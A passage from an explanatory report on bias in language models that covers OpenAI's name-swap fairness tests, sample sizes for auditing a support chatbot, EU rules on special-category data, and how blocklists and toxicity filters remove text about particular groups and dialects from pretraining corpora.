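Rates differed widely between tasks. They were highest for "write a story", and open-ended requests like this leave the model the most choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, while every later model stayed below 1% on every task. In GPT-4o mini, pairs that reversed a stereotype were about a tenth as common as pairs that fitted one, so chance can't explain most of what the judge flagged.

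Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender stereotypes. One exception was restaurant recommendations, where the model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Given how poorly GPT-4o matched human raters on race, the scores may be low partly because it missed some stereotypes.

GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and politeness, and the scores did not differ significantly by the gender or race associated with users' names. This is the result most relevant to customer service, and it is reassuring about the effect of names on answer quality, but the human check of GPT-4o's ratings covered only stereotypes and two features of wording, not accuracy.

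Some differences were too small to see in a single conversation. Across 100,000 requests, GPT-4o picked the answer given to a user with a woman's name as the one with simpler language 52.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The correlation between its judgements of simplicity and people's was only 0.48, and the researchers treat this part of the study as a proof of concept.

Across the 66 tasks, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. This is likely because ChatGPT wraps Custom Instructions in a message saying that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. A support chatbot usually gets the customer's name from an account record, so the company that writes its instructions could add a similar warning or leave the name out.

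### What reinforcement learning changed

OpenAI could also run a test that no outsider could, because it had kept versions of its models from partway through post-training. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers, using 18 tasks and a random sample of chats. Harmful gender stereotypes fell in every task and in the random sample, and the finished models' biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

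An example shows one way this could happen. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered the request "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants when the user was named Melissa, and one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was named Anthony. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A model that has learned to give everyone the correct answer has fewer chances to show a stereotype, even if the associations are still in its weights.

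That would make this result consistent with the experiments on open models, in which post-training hardly changed the preference for stereotyped sentences. Those experiments measured the probabilities that models assigned to prewritten sentences, while OpenAI measured the answers ChatGPT wrote. It would also mean that the improvement is smallest where no single answer is correct, which fits the higher rates for stories.

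The comparison doesn't show where the bias came from. The earlier versions had already been trained on sample conversations, so their stereotypes could have come from web text or from those conversations. OpenAI did not run the test on its base models, which may not follow instructions well enough to behave like chatbots.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has kept a much smaller version of the name test in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, from April 2026, lists one, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card*, from mid-2026, explains how it works. The user opens with a line such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and then makes a request, such as asking for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the differences between the responses. The test has just over 600 requests, compares only typically male and female names, and does not cover race.

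OpenAI chose this fixed set of requests because GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias in responding to them. It considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in normal use. A score of 2% on the test would become 0.2% in the card. But GPT-5.6 may have different weaknesses from a model released two years earlier. If these requests are no harder for GPT-5.6 than any others, the true rate in this example would be 2%. The card shows the scores only in a chart.

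OpenAI uses real traffic for other tests. For GPT-5.5, it removed users' identities and then estimated how often the model produces prohibited content on requests that resemble ordinary use. The GPT-5.6 card describes a simulation, based on ChatGPT traffic, that checks whether the model reasons about being tested. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* reports that OpenAI put political bias at under 0.01% in real-world use. OpenAI evidently could repeat the 2024 name study on current traffic, but the bias section of the GPT-5.6 card contains only the fixed test.

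Newer system cards also describe the limits of their hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) draws its main safety tests from difficult real conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI ran the tests on the model without the surrounding filters, so the results also don't show exactly what a user would receive.

Outside research suggests that recent models still react to who the user is. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B programming problems along with one of 18 descriptions of the developer they were helping, which varied in nationality, gender and experience. Up to 65% of the responses contained a trace of the description, such as a greeting from the developer's culture, even though the description had nothing to do with the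 problem.

The effect on the code was smaller and less consistent. Gemini's accuracy fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points when it had a description, while GPT-OSS became more accurate with all 18 descriptions. A change in the same direction for every group comes mostly from having a profile, whichever group it describes. A company that adds customer profiles to its chatbot's input should therefore compare answers with and without them, as well as between groups.

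### How many conversations it takes

OpenAI needed a very large sample because the harms it was looking for are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is biased, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains none of the biased ones is

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 37% for a sample of 1,000 and about 5% for 3,000. The same arithmetic gives a handy rule for a clean result. If a reviewer reads *n* conversations and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. A manager who reads 300 transcripts without finding a problem can therefore conclude only that fewer than about 1% are biased.

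Comparing two groups takes far more. To tell a rate *p* from a rate *q*, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

conversations. The difference appears squared at the bottom, so small gaps are very expensive to detect.

| Rates to tell apart | Conversations needed in each group |
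|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 45% and 55% | about 390 |

Small test sets cause the same difficulty for large companies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, the new model scored 0.827 for avoiding hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.904. The card does not mark this drop as statistically significant, which suggests that the test has too few prompts to measure such changes well.

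Errors by the judging model make rare harms even harder to find. Suppose a cheap judging model wrongly flags 1% of pairs, half in each direction, and the true rate is 0.1%. Among 100,000 pairs, it will flag about 600 that seem to fit the stereotype, including 100 real cases, and about 500 that seem to reverse it. Subtracting the reversed pairs removes the model's errors on average, but not their random variation. The difference of 100 is about three times what chance would typically produce. Among 10,000 pairs, the counts would be about 60 and 50, and a difference of ten could easily be luck.

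### A small company's support bot

A shop whose chatbot handles 200 conversations a day would need almost eight months to collect 23,500 from each of two groups of equal size. If one group makes up 10% of customers and gets biased answers at the higher rate, the shop would need about 165,000 conversations in total, which would take more than two years to collect. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the model, so the early conversations will have come from a different model than the one in use.

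So a small company can't realistically measure a rare bias from its own logs, but it can still find common ones. If its chatbot offers vouchers to 55% of one group and 45% of another, as in the earlier example about support transcripts, a few hundred test questions should reveal it. The company can ask the same questions under different names, which usually takes fewer tests than comparing real customers because both groups have identical complaints. The questions need to differ from one another, because near-repeats add little evidence, as in the Rufus audit.

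It also helps to test the requests that leave the chatbot the most freedom. OpenAI's study found the most bias in open-ended tasks. In customer support, these might be goodwill payments, complaints with no clear remedy and product advice. If bias is ten times as common there, the company needs only about a tenth as many tests. For decisions about money, a fixed rule may be cheaper than testing. A chatbot that must offer a £5 voucher whenever a parcel is over three days late has little room to treat customers differently.

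Finding very rare harms is mainly a job for the model's developer, who can pool conversations from many users. But the developer's figures come from its own chatbot under its own instructions. A shop that fine-tunes the model, or adds customer records to its input, can't assume that a published rate of 0.1% still applies.

### What European law allows

Name swaps can't detect every bias, because customers from different groups also write differently and ask about different things. To find out whether real customers get unequal service, a company has to know which group each customer belongs to, and most companies don't. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of "special categories" of personal data. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation.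 Guessing customers' ethnicity from their surnames would probably count as processing such data. Gender and age are not special categories, so a company can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.

The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. These are the companies that develop AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added Article 4a, which extends this exception to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the companies that use AI systems in their work. An ordinary support chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk, so a shop could not have used the old exception but may be able to use the new one.

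The permission is narrow. The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The company must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
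- Only authorised people, bound to confidentiality, have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition encourages companies to use invented test conversations. A shop that suspects its chatbot treats customers differently by name can test this by swapping the names in such conversations, so it would struggle to justify recording anyone's ethnicity. It would have a better case if it suspected that the problem came from how real customers write, because invented questions reproduce that badly.

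The ban on access by others could cause problems for small companies. OpenAI ran its judging model on its own systems, but a shop would probably rent one from another company and would have to send that company the conversations. Article 4a doesn't specify whether a supplier that processes data on the shop's behalf counts as another party, so a shop would need legal advice before trying this. The same question applies to outside auditors.

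Even with the permission, customers would still have to state their ethnicity or religion, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. To measure a rare bias with sample sizes like those above, a company would need sensitive details about tens of thousands of people, which would be hard to defend as strictly necessary for a shop's chatbot.

Companies can use Article 4a now, because the amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 placed it in a part of the AI Act that already applied. The duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine their data for bias, start later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 4a explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias in other systems, so a company that never checks its support chatbot does not break this rule.

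*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists special-category data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards". The worry is reasonable, because a leaked file linking customers to their religion or health could do more damage than a biased chatbot does. But a briefing by the European Disability Forum, EDF (2026), stresses that biased AI can harm people with disabilities. A name doesn't indicate whether someone has a disability, so a test like OpenAI's would miss bias against these customers. To find it, a company would have to write its test questions with disabled people or ask its customers directly.

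## Whose text is removed when web data is cleaned

Developers can try to reduce bias before training by filtering hostile text out of the corpus. Filters remove some of it, but they also delete harmless text, and some groups lose more of it than others. The best-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from Common Crawl and used to train the T5 models.

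### The C4 blocklist

The researchers started with Common Crawl's snapshot of the web from April 2019. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) gives the rules they applied:

- Keep only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop and have at least three words.
- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop every page that contains any word on a public blocklist.
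- Drop lines that mention JavaScript, and pages that contain a curly bracket (a sign of computer code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum".
- Keep one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once.
- Drop pages that a language detector doesn't rate as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

The blocklist came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, which made it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. It has 403 words, according to *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). In the notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, Shutterstock gives its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and warns that the answer is subjective. This question is sensible for a photo site, but it's a poor way to decide whether a model should learn from a page.

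The filtering program deletes a whole page if any word on it matches the list. It ignores what the word means in context, so a clinic's page that mentions "sex" once is deleted along with pornography. C4's builders, who were mainly trying to make the corpus more useful rather than fairer, grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with tasks such as translation.

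*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut the amount of text by 21%, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the remaining ones (roughly 1,400 tokens compared with 430).

Long pages are at a disadvantage because every extra word is another chance of a match. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and the words are independent, a page of *n* words has a match with probability

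1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which is about 4% for 400 words and 13% for 1,400. Real words aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a long medical article or court judgment is more at risk than a short advert.

### What the blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion, gaming and baby care.

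They then checked which groups the deleted pages mentioned, using a measure called pointwise mutual information. For this purpose it amounts to

log (share of pages mentioning the group that the blocklist deletes / share of all pages that it deletes)

A score of zero means that pages about the group are removed as often as other pages. The scores were highest for words about sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", and lower for racial and ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of 50 documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore text the blocklist was meant to remove. But the blocklist also removed pages about same-sex marriage and dating, which a model needs to learn that gay people do ordinary things.

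The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the dialect it most resembled, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data about where the tweets' writers lived.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Share deleted by the blocklist | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
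| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The 42% figure may be too high for ordinary writing in African American English. The dialect program classifies pages by their words, and some words on the blocklist, such as a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, are probably strong signs of the dialect. A page with such a word is more likely both to be labeled as African American English and to be deleted.

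Based on the table, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of C4 even without the blocklist, so the blocklist wasn't the main reason for the dialect's scarcity. Much of the shortage must come from the web itself or from the other filtering rules. The language detector may be one cause, since such tools sometimes mistake dialect for a foreign language.

Even so, deleting two-fifths of an already tiny amount of text makes the shortage worse. Dodge and colleagues warn that models will perform poorly on text from and about these groups, which may partly explain Rufus's trouble with dialect questions. They advise against using blocklists at all. The blocklist even affected T5's vocabulary of word fragments, which was built from the cleaned text. The vocabulary has no single fragment for "sex", so the model processes the word as "s" and "ex".

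Some developers have since narrowed their blocklists. Olmo 3's, for example, applies only to page addresses. Others still delete whole documents. *Fietje* (2024), the report on a small Dutch model, has a blocklist that includes "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for a bag. A shop's chatbot trained on the filtered text would have seen few Dutch pages about bags. The report acknowledges the ambiguity but accepts it because Fietje continued the training of an existing model, so its developer cared more about clean text than about keeping every useful page.

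### How toxicity filters make mistakes

A toxicity filter learns from examples instead of using a fixed list. People label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless, and a classifier learns to predict the labels. The classifier gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes everything above a chosen threshold. Because the filter weighs the words together, it can keep a page of sexual health advice and delete an insult that contains no swear words. But nobody can look up why it deleted a particular page.

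A toxicity classifier can flag harmless text and miss hostile text. For example, it may score the invented sentence "My deaf Muslim grandmother is the funniest person I know" as toxic because "deaf" and "Muslim" often occurred in abusive comments in its training data. It may fail to flag "We stopped letting flats to those families, and the building has been so much cleaner since" because every word is polite, even though the sentence is hostile.

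In practice, toxicity classifiers both flag harmless text and miss hateful text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Google's Perspective API, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. In early tests by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, the API scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged replies arguing against hate speech and missed hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise.

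Lowering a filter's threshold removes more hostile text but also more harmless text. Applying the same threshold to everyone can still treat groups differently. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), a public classifier called toxic-bert gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68 and the same sentence about a Muslim 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.70 would delete only the sentence about the Muslim.

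Developers often choose the threshold without knowing what a score means. Perspective's scores assume that half of all texts are toxic, Hartmann and colleagues explain. Suppose that a score of 0.8 is correct for such an even mixture, so the odds that the text is toxic are 4 to 1. In a corpus where only 4% of pages are toxic, the odds become

4 × (0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 0.17

or a probability of about 14%. Six out of seven pages with that score would be harmless.

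Another approach is to delete a fixed share of documents. For the open multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 3.9% of pages in FineWeb, the source of Apertus's English text, were toxic. If that estimate is right, more than a fifth of the deleted English pages were harmless by their definition, even if the classifier ranked every page perfectly.

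The people who label the examples also shape the result. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if *either* was true. Jigsaw also didn't document who the annotators were. Ghimire cites Sap and colleagues, who found that the labels in several hate speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. A classifier trained on those labels will learn the same association.

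In Ghimire's own test, toxic-bert gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 in Standard American English. But he assumed that all the tweets were harmless and didn't match them for content, so some of the gap may be due to real insults or more swearing.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) avoids part of this problem by translating the same prompts into several dialects, though it tests filters for image generators, not for training data. One filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. Its error rate for Indian English was the same as for Standard American English. Another filter, OMod, caught less of the toxic text when it was in dialect. So a developer can't assume that every filter is harsher on dialect. A filter that is more lenient on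 a dialect also does harm, because it leaves more of the abuse written in that dialect in the corpus.

Missing context causes many of the remaining errors. Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It also processes only the first 501 characters, so a developer who submits whole web pages is checking only their opening paragraphs. Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change, and one later version labelled 49% fewer texts toxic in a standard test set. Two developers who filtered the same pages with the same threshold in different years could therefore have ended up with different corpora. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat their work after that.

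Toxicity filters may get the blame for losses that other filters cause. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, found that how well an open model predicted a term correlated significantly with the term's score on a "quality" filter, but not with its toxicity score. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer who removes a biased toxicity filter could still have too little queer slang in the training data.

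### Seven filters on the same web pages

Much of the evidence about C4 concerns one old blocklist. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same text to see whether newer filters have the same side effect. They also surveyed technical reports.

Their survey describes how developers' filtering and reporting have changed. Developers of early models such as BERT trusted their sources, including Wikipedia and books, and didn't check them for harmful text. Around 2021, after researchers criticised web corpora, more developers filtered their data and published the details. Recent reports give much less detail. Google's Gemma report, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without explaining how they work. Meta's developers detected toxic text in Llama 3's data but didn't remove it at that point, and used the information later in the process.

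For the test, Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. A program found people's names and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people from outside the West and for minorities within it, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

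| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
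| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

With every filter aimed at harmful text, a group of women had the highest removal rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters reduce harmful text but also make vulnerable groups rarer in the corpus. The pattern for women is consistent, but the effect on their share of mentions is small: 21.5% before filtering and 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list. The gap with Perspective is too small to matter. The results for origin are mixed, since the Shutterstock list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial people than of Westerners of the same gender.

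The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. The Shutterstock list mostly caught sexual words, while the Hatebase list caught words about race and sexuality, along with the phrase "married to". Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. The Western women whose mentions were removed most often were pornographic actors, and Stranisci and Hardmeier don't consider the loss of that text necessarily bad.

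The test has two main gaps. It covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't measure what happens to a post by an unknown gay teenager. Also, no person checked whether the flagged sentences were harmful.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, added human judgments. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (chat filters such as Llama Guard 3). They also counted words for groups, such as "transgender", as well as names. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences in their Common Crawl sample. The table shows what share of those sentences each system flagged, by the group mentioned. (It omits the fourth filter, HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.)

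| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's FastText classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter flagged. The table leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so this is not the list's share of all sentences about transgender people. Suppose that the list flags 40 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and that the other filters flag 40 more about the first group but only 12 more about the second. The list's share is then 50% for the first group and 77% for the second, although it flagged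 the same number of sentences about each. The audit therefore can't show how much more text about transgender people the filters would remove from a whole corpus.

The figures for Central Americans need even more caution. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences for this group. Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Rates this high could mean that many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as sexual adverts.

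Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts. The students would have kept it, and a pharmacy's chatbot would need text like it.

The students' decisions are good evidence that the systems flag a lot of acceptable text, but the percentages are rough. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are probably harder to judge than average. The students also differed on 15% of their decisions. They removed some adverts for sex work because the adverts objectified women, but kept similar ones so that sex workers would remain visible in the corpus.

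The filters also missed harmful text. Among the sentences that had passed all four filters, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 for toxic language or harmful portrayals of groups. The true number may be much lower, since the students rejected most guardrail verdicts.

### What filtering does to the counts

The earlier example had 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the hostile sentences about each group and nothing else.

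| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 6 |
| After filtering | 12 of 952 (1.3%) | 2 of 992 (0.2%) | 6.25 |

A model trained on the filtered text would write hostile words about both groups far less often, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 5 percentage points to about 1. But the ratio would stay near six to one, so a test that divides one probability by the other would show no improvement.

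If the filter also wrongly deletes 20% of the harmless sentences about group A and 2% of those about group B, 12 of the remaining 764 sentences about group A are hostile, compared with 2 of 972 about group B. The ratio between the two hostile shares rises to 7.6, and the filter has removed almost a quarter of the sentences about group A. Deleting harmless sentences about a group makes the hostile ones a larger share of the training text about that group.

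Stereotypes in polite language pass every such filter. If 300 of the harmless sentences about group A describe its members as cleaners, a filter that removes only hostile text leaves all 300, and their share rises from 30% to 31.5%. A real difference between groups survived filtering in C4, where Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was only 1.4 to 2 points with two other word lists, so its size is uncertain.

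### The case for filtering

Defenders of filtering can point out that without it, models train on the hostile text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering, and argued for more careful selection. In the count example, an imperfect filter still removes four-fifths of the hostile sentences, which matters more to a customer than an unchanged ratio. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also provides some direct support, reporting that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias in small models. Stranisci and colleagues don't want developers to give up on filtering either, and warn that opponents of measures against hate speech could misuse their results.

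Many of the errors described here also look fixable. A filter can delete one sentence instead of a whole page. It can also use a language model to separate text that promotes hatred from text that discusses it, as Mendu and colleagues did with partial success. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers publish how often each filter flags text about different groups and consult those groups about how the corpus represents them. These steps take time and money, but a developer can build a filter once and use it on billions of pages.

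Better filters would still leave unequal counts, so some researchers favour rebalancing the text, for example by adding harmless sentences. To lower group A's rate from 6% to group B's 1% without deleting anything, a developer would need to add 5,000 harmless sentences, five times the original amount. That much text may not exist for a group that people rarely write about.

Another way is to copy every sentence with the groups swapped. Each group then has 2,000 sentences, 70 of them hostile, so both rates are 3.5% and their ratio is exactly one, but group B's rate has more than tripled. Filtering first and then swapping works better, leaving each group with 14 hostile sentences out of 1,944, or 0.7%. Swapping also deals with polite stereotypes, which filters can't. It works less well when the swapped sentence makes no sense, as can happen with sentences about a group's history or religious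 holidays.

A developer can also choose sources with less bias. In C4's New York Times articles, the share of positive words differed by 4.5 percentage points between "Jewish" and "Arab", and in its Al Jazeera articles there was almost no difference. But the Al Jazeera text was much more negative about both, with around 42% positive words, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that choosing websites could correct many kinds of bias at once.

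Outsiders can check filtering choices only if they can see what a developer removed. Dodge and colleagues could check C4 because its builders had published their filtering code, and Dodge's team then released the versions with and without the blocklist. Most developers of recent models publish neither their filtering code nor the text it removed.

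## Experiments that train models with and without toxic text

To learn how filtering a corpus changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models on different versions of the corpus and compare them, because counting what a filter removes can't show this. Training is expensive, so nearly all of the experiments use small models. Most measure toxicity, not social bias. Removing toxic text usually makes the base model less toxic, and one study found that it also reduces stereotyping. But several experiments suggest that a model trained on some toxic text is better at recognising it and easier to correct afterwards.

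### A trade-off between writing and recognising toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the training text at a time. For one set of models, they used C4 without its blocklist and removed every page that Perspective API scored above a threshold for toxicity. The loosest threshold, 0.95, kept 98% of the text, and the strictest, 0.3, kept 61%.

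They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive language and tested how well it recognised new ones. Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The model that recognised it best was trained after an "inverse" filter had removed the least toxic 8% of the text.

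Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose which pages to delete and to score the models' output. If Perspective wrongly rates text in a dialect as toxic, a model that has stopped writing in that dialect will score as less toxic. They also cite earlier evidence that detoxification makes models worse at predicting text from under-represented communities.

The strictest filter lowered average scores on unrelated questions by 2.7%, though this may only be because it left less text for training. A filter that kept "high-quality" pages made the models more toxic. This may be partly because the filter's classifier rates books highly, and books contain a lot of swearing and sex.

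The researchers trained another set of models on the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 collections, with a different source removed for each model. Removing social sources, which were about 1% of the text, hardly changed toxic output. Removing books lowered the combined toxicity score by 6.2%. Much of that drop came from prompts about gender, race and religion, the part of the test closest to social bias. On those prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.6% to 4.0%, but the margins of error were 0.7 and 0.8 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers trained each model only once.

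They concluded that developers should care more about a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, since later training can curb toxic output. In 2023 this was mostly a recommendation, because they hadn't tested whether models that had read more toxic text were easier to correct.

### Deleting toxic sentences from a small corpus

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (January 2026) describes the most direct test of whether toxic text causes social bias. BabyLMs are models trained on about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. The 100-million-word corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, but the researchers' classifiers still labelled 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of those sentences and agreed with most of the labels.

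The model is related to BERT and, like RoBERTa, can't hold a conversation. The study reports that training took just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 500 for BERT, but doesn't give the model's number of parameters. The bias score is the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet results.

The researchers trained the model on the original corpus and on three altered versions:

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language ability |
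|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B rewrites the toxic sentences | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Toxic sentences deleted | clearly lower | slightly lower |
| As many non-toxic sentences deleted | smaller drop than with toxic sentences | slightly lower |

The last version, which deletes harmless sentences, is a control for language ability. Models that are better at language tend to score as more biased on these tests, with a correlation of 0.83 among nine BabyLMs, so anything that makes a model worse might also make it look less biased. Deleting harmless sentences hurt language ability just as much but reduced bias less, so the loss of language ability doesn't fully explain the drop in bias.

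The control does not account for how often the deleted sentences mention social groups. Toxic sentences probably mention these groups more often than ordinary ones do, so deleting them also removes mentions of the groups. A model that has learned little about a group may choose between the paired sentences almost at random, which gives a perfect score of 50. To rule this out, the researchers would need to delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often. This matters because real filters remove some groups' text more than others', as Dodge and colleagues found in C4.

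The researchers were surprised that rewriting helped so little. They suggest that Llama may have brought its own biases into the corpus. Another possible reason is that they told Llama to remove the toxicity "without changing its meaning". If a sentence abuses immigrants as lazy, a faithful rewrite may politely say that immigrants don't work hard. This removes the insult but keeps the stereotype, and CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet measure stereotyping.

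The study plots these results as curves without giving the numbers, and it shows only one run of each version. The researchers repeated a different experiment with four random seeds and got similar curves each time, which is mildly reassuring. But in Yahia and colleagues' small models, chance alone moved CrowS-Pairs scores by about 4 points, so the toxicity result needs repeating too.

One replication added gender-swapped copies of sentences to the corpus, enlarging it by 59%. This clearly reduced bias, while duplicating random sentences reduced it only a little. Randomly changing the gender or race of people mentioned throughout the corpus reduced bias even more and slightly improved the model's language ability. Neither swapping method requires developers to decide which sentences are toxic.

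### Adding 4chan to clean text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to training data instead of filtering it out. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and sexist abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so adding 4chan posts didn't reduce the amount of clean text. For each mixture, they trained two models with different random seeds on about 20 to 26 billion tokens.

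The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. They also became better at recognising toxicity, as in the 2023 experiments, and their general knowledge hardly changed. Li and colleagues argue that recognising and correcting toxicity both depend on how clearly the model represents it internally.

In Fuentes and Mueller's study, a direction in the model's internal activity represented expertise, and toxicity can have a direction too. But a model learns more concepts than its activity has dimensions, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other:

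entanglement of *i* = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept *j*

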